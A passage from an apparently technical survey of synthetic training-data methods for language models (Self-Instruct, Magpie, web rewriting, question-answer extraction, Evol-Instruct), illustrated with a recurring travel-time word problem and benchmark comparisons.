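The model still determines $p(x \mid c)$, but the developer now sets $r(c)$, the share of prompts that contain each $c$. With a list of 20 vehicles in equal shares, 10,000 requests produce about 500 ferry problems. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that many pipelines get their variety by starting from a large set of seeds, the examples or documents that go into the prompts. It also concluded that correct data mainly helps a model on familiar tasks, that varied data mainly helps on unfamiliar ones, and that improving either correctness or variety often reduces the other.

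### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 generate its own instruction data from 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote. Each seed task was an instruction with one worked example. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The prompt shows the model eight instructions, six by people and two that the model wrote earlier, and the model adds new ones.
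2. The model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. The model writes an input and an answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to match. In the other order it favoured one answer: for a task about spotting grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
4. A program discards poor or repetitive items and adds the rest to the pool.

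There are about 37 billion ways to choose six of the 175 seed tasks, so the same prompt almost never occurs twice. The filter in the last step rejects any instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing one is 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts of $m$ and $n$ words whose longest shared sequence has $\ell$ words, the balanced form of the score is $2\ell/(m+n)$.

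Suppose the pool contains the question "How long does a 300 km trip take at 60 km/h with a half-hour stop?" A new question with 200 km, 80 km/h and a one-hour stop shares 12 of its 15 words, so it scores 24/30 = 0.8 and the program discards it, although the answer is different. "If I drive 300 km at 60 km/h and rest for half an hour, when do I arrive?" shares only five words in order and scores 10/33 = 0.30, so the program keeps it, although it requires the same calculation. The filter prevents repeated wording, which is useful for teaching a model to handle many kinds of request, but it doesn't detect repeated content.

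The procedure produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and judged 92% of them valid tasks but only 58% of the answers correct. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written data, scored 40.8. The original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should, so much of the gain probably came from learning the format of an answer, which a model can also learn from wrong answers. The gains nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite all the answers, the model fine-tuned on them did 10% better in human ratings.

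*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the stronger model from the start, giving the same 175 seeds to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and collecting 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in three hours for under $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. But Alpaca often made up facts. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. As with other student models that imitate a teacher's style, a near-tie on general requests such as writing emails is weak evidence of factual knowledge. Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI banned building competing models.

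### Topics, personas and better seeds

A small seed set limits what the model will write. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, found that generated questions inherit properties of their seeds, so hard seeds produce hard questions. They therefore chose seeds to suit the student being trained. In each cycle, the student answers the available seed questions, the teacher writes new questions using the 1,000 the student was least certain about as examples, and the student trains on the new questions. Across four reasoning datasets and four small students, this gave better results than generating the same amount of data in one batch. Measuring uncertainty by the student's loss on its own answers worked at least as well as having a large model judge them.

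Lists of topics widen the range more directly. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) adds a step to Self-Instruct. The model first lists topics, a program removes duplicates, and the model then writes instructions of a given type on each topic. Personas widen the range by varying the person who faces the problem. A prompt might ask for a travel problem that a lorry driver with compulsory rest breaks would face, then one for a nurse who cycles between patients. Tu and colleagues list personas among the ways to make question-answer data larger and more varied. They also describe LinkQA, which builds a graph of connected concepts and follows paths through it, so a question can combine several concepts. A persona can change the story without changing the mathematics, so a developer who wants new kinds of problem should vary the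 concepts too.

Existing documents are the largest source of seeds. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method in which a model reads a human-written web text and writes an instruction that the text could answer. The same model then picks the best pairs for fine-tuning. The answers are as varied as the web because people wrote them. On the Alpaca leaderboard, a LLaMA model trained this way for two rounds outperformed all other LLaMA-based models that did not use distillation data.

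### Magpie: a question from an almost empty prompt

Xu (2025) argues in *Magpie* that questions written from seeds resemble those seeds too closely, and that variety falls as the dataset grows. Magpie uses no seeds and doesn't ask the model to write questions. The input to a chat model normally consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and a marker that closes the turn. Xu gave the model only the opening marker, and the model continued the text with a plausible user message, such as a question about which materials to use for building a nest. Xu then added the closing marker, and the model answered its own question.

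Magpie counters repetition because the model samples from everything a user might say, a far wider distribution than its responses to "write a question". Xu generated 4 million instructions with responses using two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 chat model. The two main datasets took 206 and 614 hours of GPU time. Xu then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter base model on 100,000 examples from Magpie and, separately, on 100,000 from Self-Instruct. The Magpie version did significantly better on every benchmark. Models fine-tuned on Magpie data also beat Meta's official chat version of that base model on AlpacaEval 2, although Meta had used more than 10 million examples. AlpacaEval 2 measures which answers a strong model prefers, so this result is better evidence of good chat behaviour than of accuracy.

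In exchange, the developer gives up control over how often a travel problem, for example, appears. The chat model's training determines that frequency, and the developer can't see it. Xu recovers some control by placing a standing instruction before the opening marker, for example that the assistant specialises in mathematics. Raising the temperature makes the questions harder and more varied but lowers their average quality.

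### Writing textbooks from the model's own knowledge

In 2023 Microsoft's phi models brought free generation to pretraining. Researchers prompted large models to write textbooks and exercises, then trained small models on this text together with web data. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the phi models, with under 2 billion parameters, outperformed models up to ten times larger. Cosmopedia, an open dataset in the same style, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral 8x7B wrote on a prepared range of topics.

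It was unclear whether the phi models' advantage came from the textbook quality of their training data or from the choice of topics. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rephrasing the Web* that the phi recipe was largely undisclosed and required billions of tokens from GPT-3.5, and that its makers could choose topics close to the tasks they wanted the models to do well on.

A test in *BeyondWeb* suggests a third explanation, that textbooks pack more information into each token. The paper compares 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text. When the other half repeated the same web text, the model averaged 45.5% over 14 benchmarks. With Cosmopedia it reached 47.1%, and with plain summaries of the web text, written by an 8-billion-parameter model given a short instruction, it reached 46.7%. The summaries thus gave most of the gain from Cosmopedia,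 which a much larger model had generated on carefully chosen topics.

### What rewriting does to a page

A rewriting model receives a web page, or part of one, with an instruction to restate it in a given form. The travel exchange might become:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original page | "hi all, first post!! 300k to my sisters on sat, prob 60 the whole way, half hr stop for the dog. how long u reckon" / "5.5 hrs mate, 5 driving + the stop. safe travels!!" |
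| Encyclopedia prose | A 300 km journey at a steady 60 km/h takes 5 hours of driving. With a half-hour stop, the total travel time is 5.5 hours. |
| Question and answer | How long does a 300 km trip take at 60 km/h with a half-hour stop? It takes 5.5 hours: 300 / 60 = 5 hours of driving, plus the stop. |

In a dialogue version, the traveller might then ask about a second half-hour stop, and the assistant would answer 6 hours. The model has to work out that answer because it is not on the page. Rewriting a page as dialogue therefore easily becomes free generation, which introduces errors. Extraction would copy the question and reply from the page almost unchanged.

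A faithful rewrite keeps all five numbers on the page. *KItCAT* (2026) reproduces a paraphrasing prompt that tells the model, "Do not remove, alter, or add any factual information," and includes nine styles so that several paraphrases of one page differ. The model may still drop information despite the instruction. For example, "A 300 km journey at 60 km/h takes five hours" is fluent and true, but it omits the stop.

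Rewrites are usually shorter than their sources. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), encyclopedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the original documents 1,243, although a limit of 1,024 tokens per rewrite accounts for some of the difference. Rewriting removes greetings and signatures, but it may also remove facts. More is lost when the input is long, so developers cut pages into pieces. If a cut separates a forum question from its reply, the model rewriting the first piece may make up an answer.

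### From WRAP to FinePhrase

Rewriting web text at scale began with *Rephrasing the Web*, which introduced Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP). Maini and colleagues used Mistral-7B to rewrite pieces of at most 300 tokens from C4, a noisy web corpus, in four styles: very simple English, encyclopedia English, terse and difficult English, and questions with answers. They then trained on equal amounts of original and rewritten text so that the model would still learn to cope with typos and untidy pages. Crude ways of varying the text, such as swapping in synonyms or deleting random words, gave much worse results than rewriting.

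Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA applied the idea to trillions of tokens in *Nemotron-CC*. After scoring web pages for quality, they had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite 403 billion tokens of low-quality text as encyclopedia prose, mainly to remove noise, which left 336 billion tokens. From 451 billion tokens of high-quality text, the model made five versions: encyclopedia prose, varied questions with answers, a condensed passage, a passage of extracted knowledge and an organised list of facts. These totalled 1.54 trillion tokens, 3.4 times the original, so that a long training run could use new wordings of the same facts instead of repeating the same pages. The researchers split the text into pieces of 512 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the prompt, because the model oversimplified longer input. A program then removed stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:" and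 any output under 50 tokens.

BeyondWeb, from DatologyAI, mixes many more kinds of rewriting, including changing the format, making the tone more instructive and restructuring the text to make it denser. Its largest reported gains over ordinary web text are 6.7 to 7.3 percentage points, for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The comparisons also do not isolate the effect of rewriting, because BeyondWeb started from a high-quality selection of one web corpus and the baseline was a different, lightly filtered corpus. The table uses one of the team's smaller experiments, which do isolate it.

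Hugging Face's FinePhrase (2026) turns each page into one of four teaching formats: a math word problem with a solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, or a step-by-step tutorial. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compared these formats with the earlier prompts on the same source text.

The table compares training with rewritten text against training on the original text alone. The scores in each row are averages over a different set of benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a row.

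| Test | Rewriting model | Model trained | Original text only | With rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP, general understanding | 7 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Nemotron-CC, low-quality pages | 12 billion | 8 billion | 52.5 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality pages | 12 billion | 8 billion | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| BeyondWeb, controlled test | 8 billion | 1 billion | 45.5 | 49.2 |
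| FinePhrase, word-problem format | 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 11.8 | 15.3 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small for a large model. In the two rows for an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, the gains are 0.9 and 1.5 points. The larger gains come from small models trained on about 20 billion tokens, and it is unclear how much of them would remain after a full-length run.

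Rewriting also uses computation that could have gone into more training. Maini and colleagues estimated that rewriting their 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours, against about 6,000 to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model, although a developer can reuse the rewritten text for many models. *RePro* (2025), which used a small model trained to rewrite faithfully, compared the two uses of computation directly. Its baseline was trained four times over on the best 28.8 billion of 72 billion web tokens, so that the total computation matched that of rewriting plus training. The model trained with rewritten text still did better in all five task categories. Rewriting now takes much less computation. FinePhrase used about 14,700 GPU hours for 486 billion tokens, while an earlier dataset, REWIRE, used about 352,000 for 400 billion with a 70-billion-parameter rewriter.

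*From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German project in which an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote 83.9 billion tokens of low-scoring text as expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the 73.3 billion tokens this produced matched models trained on text that was better to begin with. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), researchers update the rewriter when the model being pretrained stops improving, using rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to that particular model. The rewriter then produces a new batch, and pretraining continues.

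### How large the rewriter should be, and how varied the prompts

A rewriter can be small because it does not need to know the facts on the page. In the BeyondWeb experiments, rewriters of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2, compared with 45.5 without rewriting. In the FinePhrase experiments, the gains leveled off even earlier, at about 1 billion parameters. With rewriters from Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 13.8 at 270 million parameters to 15.3 at 1 billion, then stayed between 14.7 and 15.1 up to 27 billion. Repeated runs varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the apparent drop above 1 billion may be partly noise. REWIRE's complicated prompt, which asks the model to plan before it writes, was an exception that worked better with 4 billion parameters.

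A rewriter's general ability was also a poor guide to the quality of the data it produced. Of four rewriters that DatologyAI compared, the one with the lowest benchmark scores, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training data, though all four were within a point of each other. Training on the task may matter more. In the FinePhrase tests, SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning included rewriting, beat similarly sized models from five other families.

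The prompt had a much larger effect than the rewriter's size. With the same source text and the same 1-billion-parameter rewriter, the score ranged from 11.8 for the prompt that extracts knowledge to 15.3 for word problems. Encyclopedia prose scored 13.1 and question-answer pairs 14.6. Some of this difference reflects the form of the benchmarks, many of which ask questions. Compared with DCLM, a well-filtered web corpus, the table format raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered it on a test of everyday common sense from 9.3 to 7.7. A developer should therefore test models trained on rewritten data on tasks that don't resemble the rewritten text.

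A model can produce repetitive text even when it rewrites a different page each time. When the FinePhrase team gave the word-problem prompt to Qwen 3, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, all of Qwen's outputs had a problem and a solution section, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. SmolLM2's data still trained better models. The team calls the uniformity template collapse and concludes that variety matters more than strictly following the format. That may hold for pretraining, where the text mostly teaches patterns of language, but in fine-tuning for mathematics a missing solution is a serious fault.

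The evidence on mixing several styles is less settled. Maini and colleagues found that adding encyclopedia prose to question-answer text gave no benefit on question-answering benchmarks, although it slightly improved average perplexity on other kinds of text. BeyondWeb found that variety mattered in long runs. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the advantage of its mixture over ordinary web text kept growing throughout 180 billion tokens of training, whereas the advantage of Cosmopedia's single textbook style levelled off. The two results are compatible if a model gets most of the benefit of a single style early in training.

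### Choosing between rewriting and free generation

Rewriting takes its facts and breadth from the source, so it adds little knowledge. On specialist subjects such as science and medicine, WRAP's model scored 45.5, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same web text without rewriting, but a similar-sized model trained on far more real text scored 45.6. Maini and colleagues conclude that rewritten data speeds up learning but cannot supply new knowledge. A partial exception is TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where their score rose from 34.1 to 44.0, possibly because the rewriter corrected false beliefs. Rewriting can presumably introduce errors too. Su and colleagues did not check the facts in their 1.8 trillion rewritten tokens, and they suggest misinformation as a possible reason for lower scores on some tests. For example, rewriting low-quality pages lowered the score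 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 48.2 to 47.1.

Free generation can add information that the source text lacks, but only from what the generator already knows. In another BeyondWeb test, an 8-billion-parameter model continued 10 billion tokens of web text in the same style. A model trained on the text and its continuations scored 46.2%, the same as one trained on 20 billion tokens of real text and 0.7 points higher than one trained on the 10 billion tokens repeated. The generator had seen far more than 10 billion tokens during its own training, so its continuations may have added knowledge from outside the test data. They can also add the generator's errors.

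For pretraining, rewriting good pages with a small model and several prompts is the better-supported choice. Low-quality pages are worth rewriting too. In BeyondWeb's comparison, adding rewritten low-quality text to good web text scored 48.6%, compared with 45.6% when the low-quality text was not rewritten and 49.2% when rewritten high-quality text was added instead. Free generation is more useful for material that people rarely publish, such as instructions to an assistant or practice problems on a narrow topic. Conversations, for example, make up only about 3% of web text. When no document contains the answer, the developer needs a generator that is accurate on the subject or a verifier that can detect its mistakes.

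## Extracting question-answer pairs from documents

Extraction uses a model to find and copy out question-answer pairs that people have already written. Exam papers, textbooks, homework sites and forums contain millions of these pairs. By contrast, when a model rewrites a page in question-and-answer form, it writes both the questions and the answers itself.

### WebInstruct: recall, extract, refine

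*MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a pipeline that several later projects copied. Its dataset, WebInstruct, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages in which question-answer pairs are thinly scattered. Having a large model read the whole archive would cost too much, so the first step, recall, used a small classifier called fastText to find likely pages. The team trained it on 100,000 exam problems from educational sites and 100,000 random web pages, which it learned to tell apart by their short runs of words. GPT-3.5 then judged whole websites instead of single pages, which reduced the number of decisions to about 600,000. The team discarded the pages from this first pass and used the chosen sites to train a better classifier.

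In the extraction step, simple rules remove advertisements and menus, and the model Qwen-72B copies out any question-answer pairs. Its prompt includes a few examples and lets it return nothing, because otherwise it would probably invent pairs for pages that have none. In the refinement step, Qwen-72B and Mixtral-8×22B tidy the pairs and add the missing steps to bare answers. Using both models gave about twice as many refined pairs as extracted ones.

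| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| First classifier pass | 100 billion tokens |
| Sites with more than 1,000 recalled pages | about 600,000 sites |
| Sites GPT-3.5 judged likely to hold questions | about 50,000 sites |
| Second pass with the better classifier | 40 billion tokens |
| GPT-4's check of the sites | 18 million pages |
| Extraction | about 5 million pairs, from 30% of the pages |
| Refinement by two models | 10 million pairs, about 5 billion tokens |

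The large model therefore read about 12.6 million pages that contained no pair. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Documents Are What You Need for Extracting Instruction Tuning Data*, reduce this waste by alternating between choosing documents and extracting pairs from them. Their method, EQUAL, sorts documents into 1,000 clusters, extracts pairs from a few documents at a time, and measures how closely the pairs resemble a reference set. It then favors clusters whose pairs resemble that set, with a bonus for clusters it has rarely tried. EQUAL used 5 to 10 times less computation than the methods they compared it with and raised accuracy by 2.5%. For mathematics, the reference set was the training half of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that they also used for testing, so some of the gain may come from choosing documents that resemble the test.

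### The travel question, step by step

The forum exchange about the 300 km trip changes at each step:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Recalled page | "hi all, first post!! 300k to my sisters on sat, prob 60 the whole way, half hr stop for the dog. how long u reckon" / "5.5 hrs mate, 5 driving + the stop. safe travels!!" / "anyone selling a roof box?" |
| Extracted pair | Question: 300k, prob 60 the whole way, half hr stop. how long u reckon. Answer: 5.5 hrs, 5 driving + the stop. |
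| Refined pair | Question: How long does a 300 km trip take at a steady 60 km/h with a half-hour stop? Answer: The driving takes 300 / 60 = 5 hours. The stop adds half an hour, so the trip takes 5.5 hours. |

The extracted pair contains only words from the page, and the refining model added the division and the units. The traveller never wrote "km/h", but the reply implies it, because 300 km at 60 miles per hour would take only about 3 hours.

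### How much the extracted pairs help

Training on WebInstruct alone raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 38.8 to 52.8. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 11.2 to 36.7. Yue and colleagues also trained Mistral on public instruction datasets, many of which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had generated, and it averaged 53.4. Training on WebInstruct and then on the public data raised the average to 58.0. Extracted pairs were about as useful as mostly distilled ones, and the two kinds complemented each other. The public datasets had an advantage because they drew on the training problems of two of the seven benchmarks.

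Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, used the same extract-and-refine method on mathematical web pages. Their extraction prompt asks for a pair that a reader can solve without further context, and their refining prompt asks the model to add only the reasoning needed to reach the given answer. The result was 22.6 million items with 7.0 billion tokens, a small part of a corpus of 371.6 billion. To compare prompts, they continued training TinyLlama, a model of about 1 billion parameters, on 5 billion tokens of each kind of data:

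| Training data | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Well-filtered mathematical web pages | 28.3 |
| WebInstruct | 34.6 |
| New pairs, plain prompt | 39.2 |
| New pairs, prompt asking for a simple explanation | 41.3 |
| New pairs, prompt also asking for complete information | 48.8 |

Changing the prompt raised the score by 9.6 points, about twice the gap between WebInstruct and the new pairs with a plain prompt. That smaller gap may be largely due to the newer models that Zhou and colleagues used. On a wider set of benchmarks, the new pairs beat ordinary web pages only with the most detailed prompt, scoring 23.6 against 19.6.

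Textbooks are a more reliable source than the open web. In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) divided 12,800 university textbooks into chunks of 4,096 tokens and extracted 945,683 pairs. They removed near-duplicate questions, which left 767,893 pairs, then refined these and used a model to remove any that were still faulty, which left 728,767. Removing benchmark questions reduced the final dataset, TextbookReasoning, to 651,840 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on it averaged 58.3 on 14 benchmarks, about the same as its base model's official chat version (58.8). On SciBench, a test of scientific calculations, it scored 44.1, compared with 23.4 for a model trained on a multiple-choice dataset with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

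Skipping refinement reduced the average from 58.3 to 13.2. Textbook answers often omit the working, so a model trained on them probably learns to state results immediately. The drop may overstate the loss of knowledge. On five general science benchmarks, the model averaged 4.3, which is lower than random guessing would score because three of them are multiple choice. The model may often have given answers in a form the scoring program could not read.

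Specialist forums are another source of question-answer pairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026) describes 193,133 pairs extracted from BioStars, a forum for biologists who write software. Generating them took about a month with 12 parallel threads. Filtering out incomplete, irrelevant or overlong answers left 154,282 pairs, or 80%.

### Keeping the document as the answer

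Instruction backtranslation uses a human-written text as the answer and has a model write the question. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the answer, then ran it on 502,133 passages, each the text under a heading on a web page. A second model, trained on the same pairs to answer instructions, graded each new pair out of 5, and only 41,821 (8%) scored 4.5 or more. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered pairs did not make a model better at following instructions, however many were used, but fine-tuning on the highest-scoring pairs did.

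The method works for passages that were not written to answer a question, which make up most of the web. But the invented question may not fit the passage. Given only "5.5 hrs mate, 5 driving + the stop", a model might write "How long will the drive take with a stop?", which nobody can answer without the distance and the speed. Extraction keeps the traveller's original question, which includes both.

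*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a step in which Llama-2-70B-chat rewrites the human passage as a better answer. The paper compares the passages with distilled answers, which the same model wrote without seeing them, using MAUVE, a measure of the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The original passages scored 0.03 and the rewritten ones 0.34, while two batches of distilled answers scored 0.96 against each other. Rewriting therefore made the text more like distilled text, although a large gap remained. A model fine-tuned on 25,600 rewritten answers beat an older OpenAI model in 90.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 87.6% for one fine-tuned on distilled answers to the same questions.

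### Where extraction ends and rewriting begins

The methods differ in who writes each part of the pair:

| Method | Question | Final answer | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction without refinement | Person | Person | Person, if there is any |
| Extraction with refinement | Person, reworded by a model | Person | Partly or wholly a model |
| Instruction backtranslation | Model | Person | Person, if there is any |
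| Rewriting a page as questions and answers | Model | Model, from the page | Model, from the page |
| Distillation | Person or model | Model | Model |

A question-answer pair can reasonably be called extracted if the question and final answer were both already in the document, even if a model corrected the wording and filled in the steps. If the model chose what to ask or worked out a new answer, the pair is rewritten or generated. Most of the tokens in an extracted pair may therefore be synthetic if a model has refined it.

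Fan and colleagues tested whether the textbook's own solution still matters once a strong model is available. They chose 55,000 hard questions and replaced the refined answers with solutions that DeepSeek-V3 wrote without seeing the book. The average score was 58.28 with the new solutions and 58.33 with the refined answers. The replaced answers made up only about 8% of the dataset, so a large difference was unlikely.

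### Errors specific to extraction

When an extracted answer repeats a mistake from the page, refinement can make the mistake harder to see. If the forum reply had said "5 hrs", a refining model that followed its instructions would have added 300 / 60 = 5 and produced a tidy, incorrect solution. This happened with a WebInstruct pair that Yue and colleagues list among their good examples. The quiz question asks which of four remarks is not biased language, and the page gives "I think I've been gypped" as the answer, although "gypped" comes from "Gypsy" and many people consider it a slur against Roma. The refining model kept the answer and added an explanation that the remark does not directly target a specific group.

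In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt WebInstruct with stricter checks. They went back to the original web pages, removed questions without a clearly human-written answer, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to select about 1 million questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash then attempted each question eight times. The team removed questions where no attempt matched the page's answer, which they assumed were broken, and questions where all eight matched, which they assumed were too easy. They also removed mathematics below university level, partly explaining why only about 230,000 of the original 5 million questions remained.

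This test can discard valid pairs and keep wrong ones. Suppose a valid question is so hard that the model solves it in only 5% of attempts. All eight attempts fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, so the test discards the question about two times in three. Suppose instead that the page incorrectly says the trip takes 5 hours, and the model gives the same answer in 10% of its attempts because it forgets the stop. At least one of the eight attempts matches the wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, so the test keeps the wrong pair more often than not. If resources allow, developers should also check a sample of the surviving answers by hand.

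Pairs can also lose the context they depend on. Some methods produce questions that make sense only beside the source document, such as "What club does Helen like?", an example from *FineInstructions* (2026). That paper's pipeline produces standalone pairs by matching documents to instruction templates. *Logics-STEM* (2026) reports excluding questions that lack a required image, are incomplete or have no solution. In exam booklets, the solutions may be in a separate section, too far from the problems for the model to read both at once. *MathNet* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems from national booklets, checks each match with a program, then GPT-4.1, then human annotators. Fan and colleagues gave the refining model the source passage so that it could restore missing information. Even so, their filter removed 39,126 of 767,893 refined pairs (5%) for faults such as references to outside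 material and contradictory reasoning.

Refinement also introduces errors. Human annotators compared 50 refined pairs from WebInstruct with the extracted versions and judged 78% improved, but found new errors in 10%. That is five pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. At 10%, refinement would have introduced errors into about 1 million of the 10 million pairs. In one refined pair, the model attributed a fall in a country's exports to that country's own tariffs on imports.

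Extraction is also unusually likely to pick up benchmark questions, because benchmarks take some of their questions from the exam sites it searches. Yue and colleagues removed pages that shared a run of ten words with a test question or answer, and Zhou and colleagues used a run of thirteen. Neither rule would match the travel question to "A car covers 300 km at 60 km/h and rests for 30 minutes. Find the total time." Fan and colleagues had a model compare each question with its five nearest benchmark questions, which removed 76,927 pairs, or 11% of what was left. The same check found 164,000 leaked questions in another science dataset whose builders had already searched for shared runs of words. Removing the leaks lowered TextbookReasoning's average only from 58.57 to 58.33.

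Finally, extraction can only find what people have written in question form. In the textbooks Fan and colleagues used, 63% of the chunks from mathematics books contained a question, compared with about 7% in the other subjects. Mathematics also makes up 68% of WebInstruct. Developers will soon run out of pairs to extract if they want problems in a subject where people rarely publish exercises, or problems harder than the published ones.

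## Evolving examples into harder ones

Because few hard exercises are published, evolution uses a model to rewrite existing problems, often in several passes. Each pass can make a problem harder, but it can also make it invalid.

### Evol-Instruct: six ways to rewrite an instruction

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WizardLM*, describe Evol-Instruct, which Microsoft researchers first released in 2023. It has six rewriting prompts. Five are "in-depth" and make an instruction harder in a particular way. The sixth, "in-breadth", asks for a completely new instruction in the same subject, similar in length and difficulty but on something rarer. For the question about the 300 km trip at 60 km/h with a half-hour stop, they might produce:

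| Operation | Possible rewrite | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constraint | The last 100 km have a speed limit of 50 km/h. | 5.83 hours |
| Deepen | How does the average speed, stop included, depend on a stop of *s* hours? | 300 / (5 + *s*) km/h |
| Make concrete | The vehicle is an electric car, and the stop is for charging. | 5.5 hours |
| Require more reasoning | The driver covers the second 150 km 20% slower. | 6.125 hours |
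| Complicate the input | A table lists legs of 100, 120 and 80 km at 50, 60 and 80 km/h. | 5.5 hours |
| In-breadth | How long does a barge take to cover 24 km at 8 km/h with a 20-minute wait at each of three locks? | 4 hours |

The electric car makes the question longer but no harder, which is a common result of rewriting.

The in-depth prompts ask for a version that is "a bit harder" for models such as GPT-4 but still reasonable to a person, and they allow only 10 to 20 extra words. Xu and colleagues kept the steps small because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the trained model generalise worse. The same model that rewrote the instruction then answers it. The pipeline discards a rewrite in any of four cases:

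- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original.
- The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that the model could not respond.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The rewrite contains phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

The original instruction then goes back into the pool and is tried again in the next pass. None of the four rules checks whether an answer is correct.

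### How much evolution helped WizardLM

Xu and colleagues started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and evolved them in four passes, choosing one of the six prompts at random for each instruction. After 624,000 requests to ChatGPT, they had about 250,000 instructions with answers. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a random 70,000 of these to produce WizardLM.

They also retrained Alpaca on 70,000 instructions that had not been evolved, with answers from ChatGPT. The base model, amount of data and source of answers were the same, and only the instructions differed. Vicuna, another LLaMA model, had been trained on 70,000 conversations that people had shared. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

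| Model | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, retrained | 43.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Vicuna | 54.6 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| WizardLM, 70,000 examples | 59.0 | 37.2 | 24.0 |
| WizardLM, all 250,000 | 60.3 | 37.5 | 25.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 76.2 | 80.8 | 48.1 |

Evolving the instructions raised the average by 15.5 points, whereas using 3.6 times as many evolved examples added only 1.3.

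An earlier version of *WizardLM* (2023) reported that human judges preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of a 7-billion-parameter WizardLM overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%, but preferred WizardLM's on the hardest instructions, by 42.9% to 35.0%. The test had only 218 instructions, so the hardest group was small. The benchmark scores are better evidence of ability, and they put even the larger WizardLM far behind ChatGPT in mathematics and code.

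### Auto Evol-Instruct: a model improves the rewriting prompt

A method of making tasks harder in one subject may not work in another. Asking for a faster program works for code but not for conversation, so people had to design new operations for each subject. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Auto Evol-Instruct, a method that automates this design.

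It starts with a general prompt that tells the rewriting model to list ways to make an instruction harder, plan a combination of them, rewrite the instruction and review the result. The rewriting model applies this prompt to ten instructions over one or more passes. A second model, the optimiser, reads the rewrites, notes faults such as a lack of added difficulty, and revises the prompt. It does this five times independently, and the system keeps the revision with the lowest failure rate on 50 other instructions:

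$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{r} F(r)}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of test instructions, and $F(r)$ is 1 if the answer $r$ shows that the rewrite failed and 0 otherwise. Four failures in 50 instructions give a failure rate of 8%. The cycle then repeats, ten times by default.

The test for a failed rewrite is whether the answer to it contains certain phrases. An answer that begins with "Thank you" and ends with a question mark suggests the rewrite no longer asks for anything. "Please provide" suggests the rewrite lost information, as when a request to classify a dog, a cat and an ant turned into a long list of criteria without the animals. A contradictory problem would still pass this test if the answer was confident.

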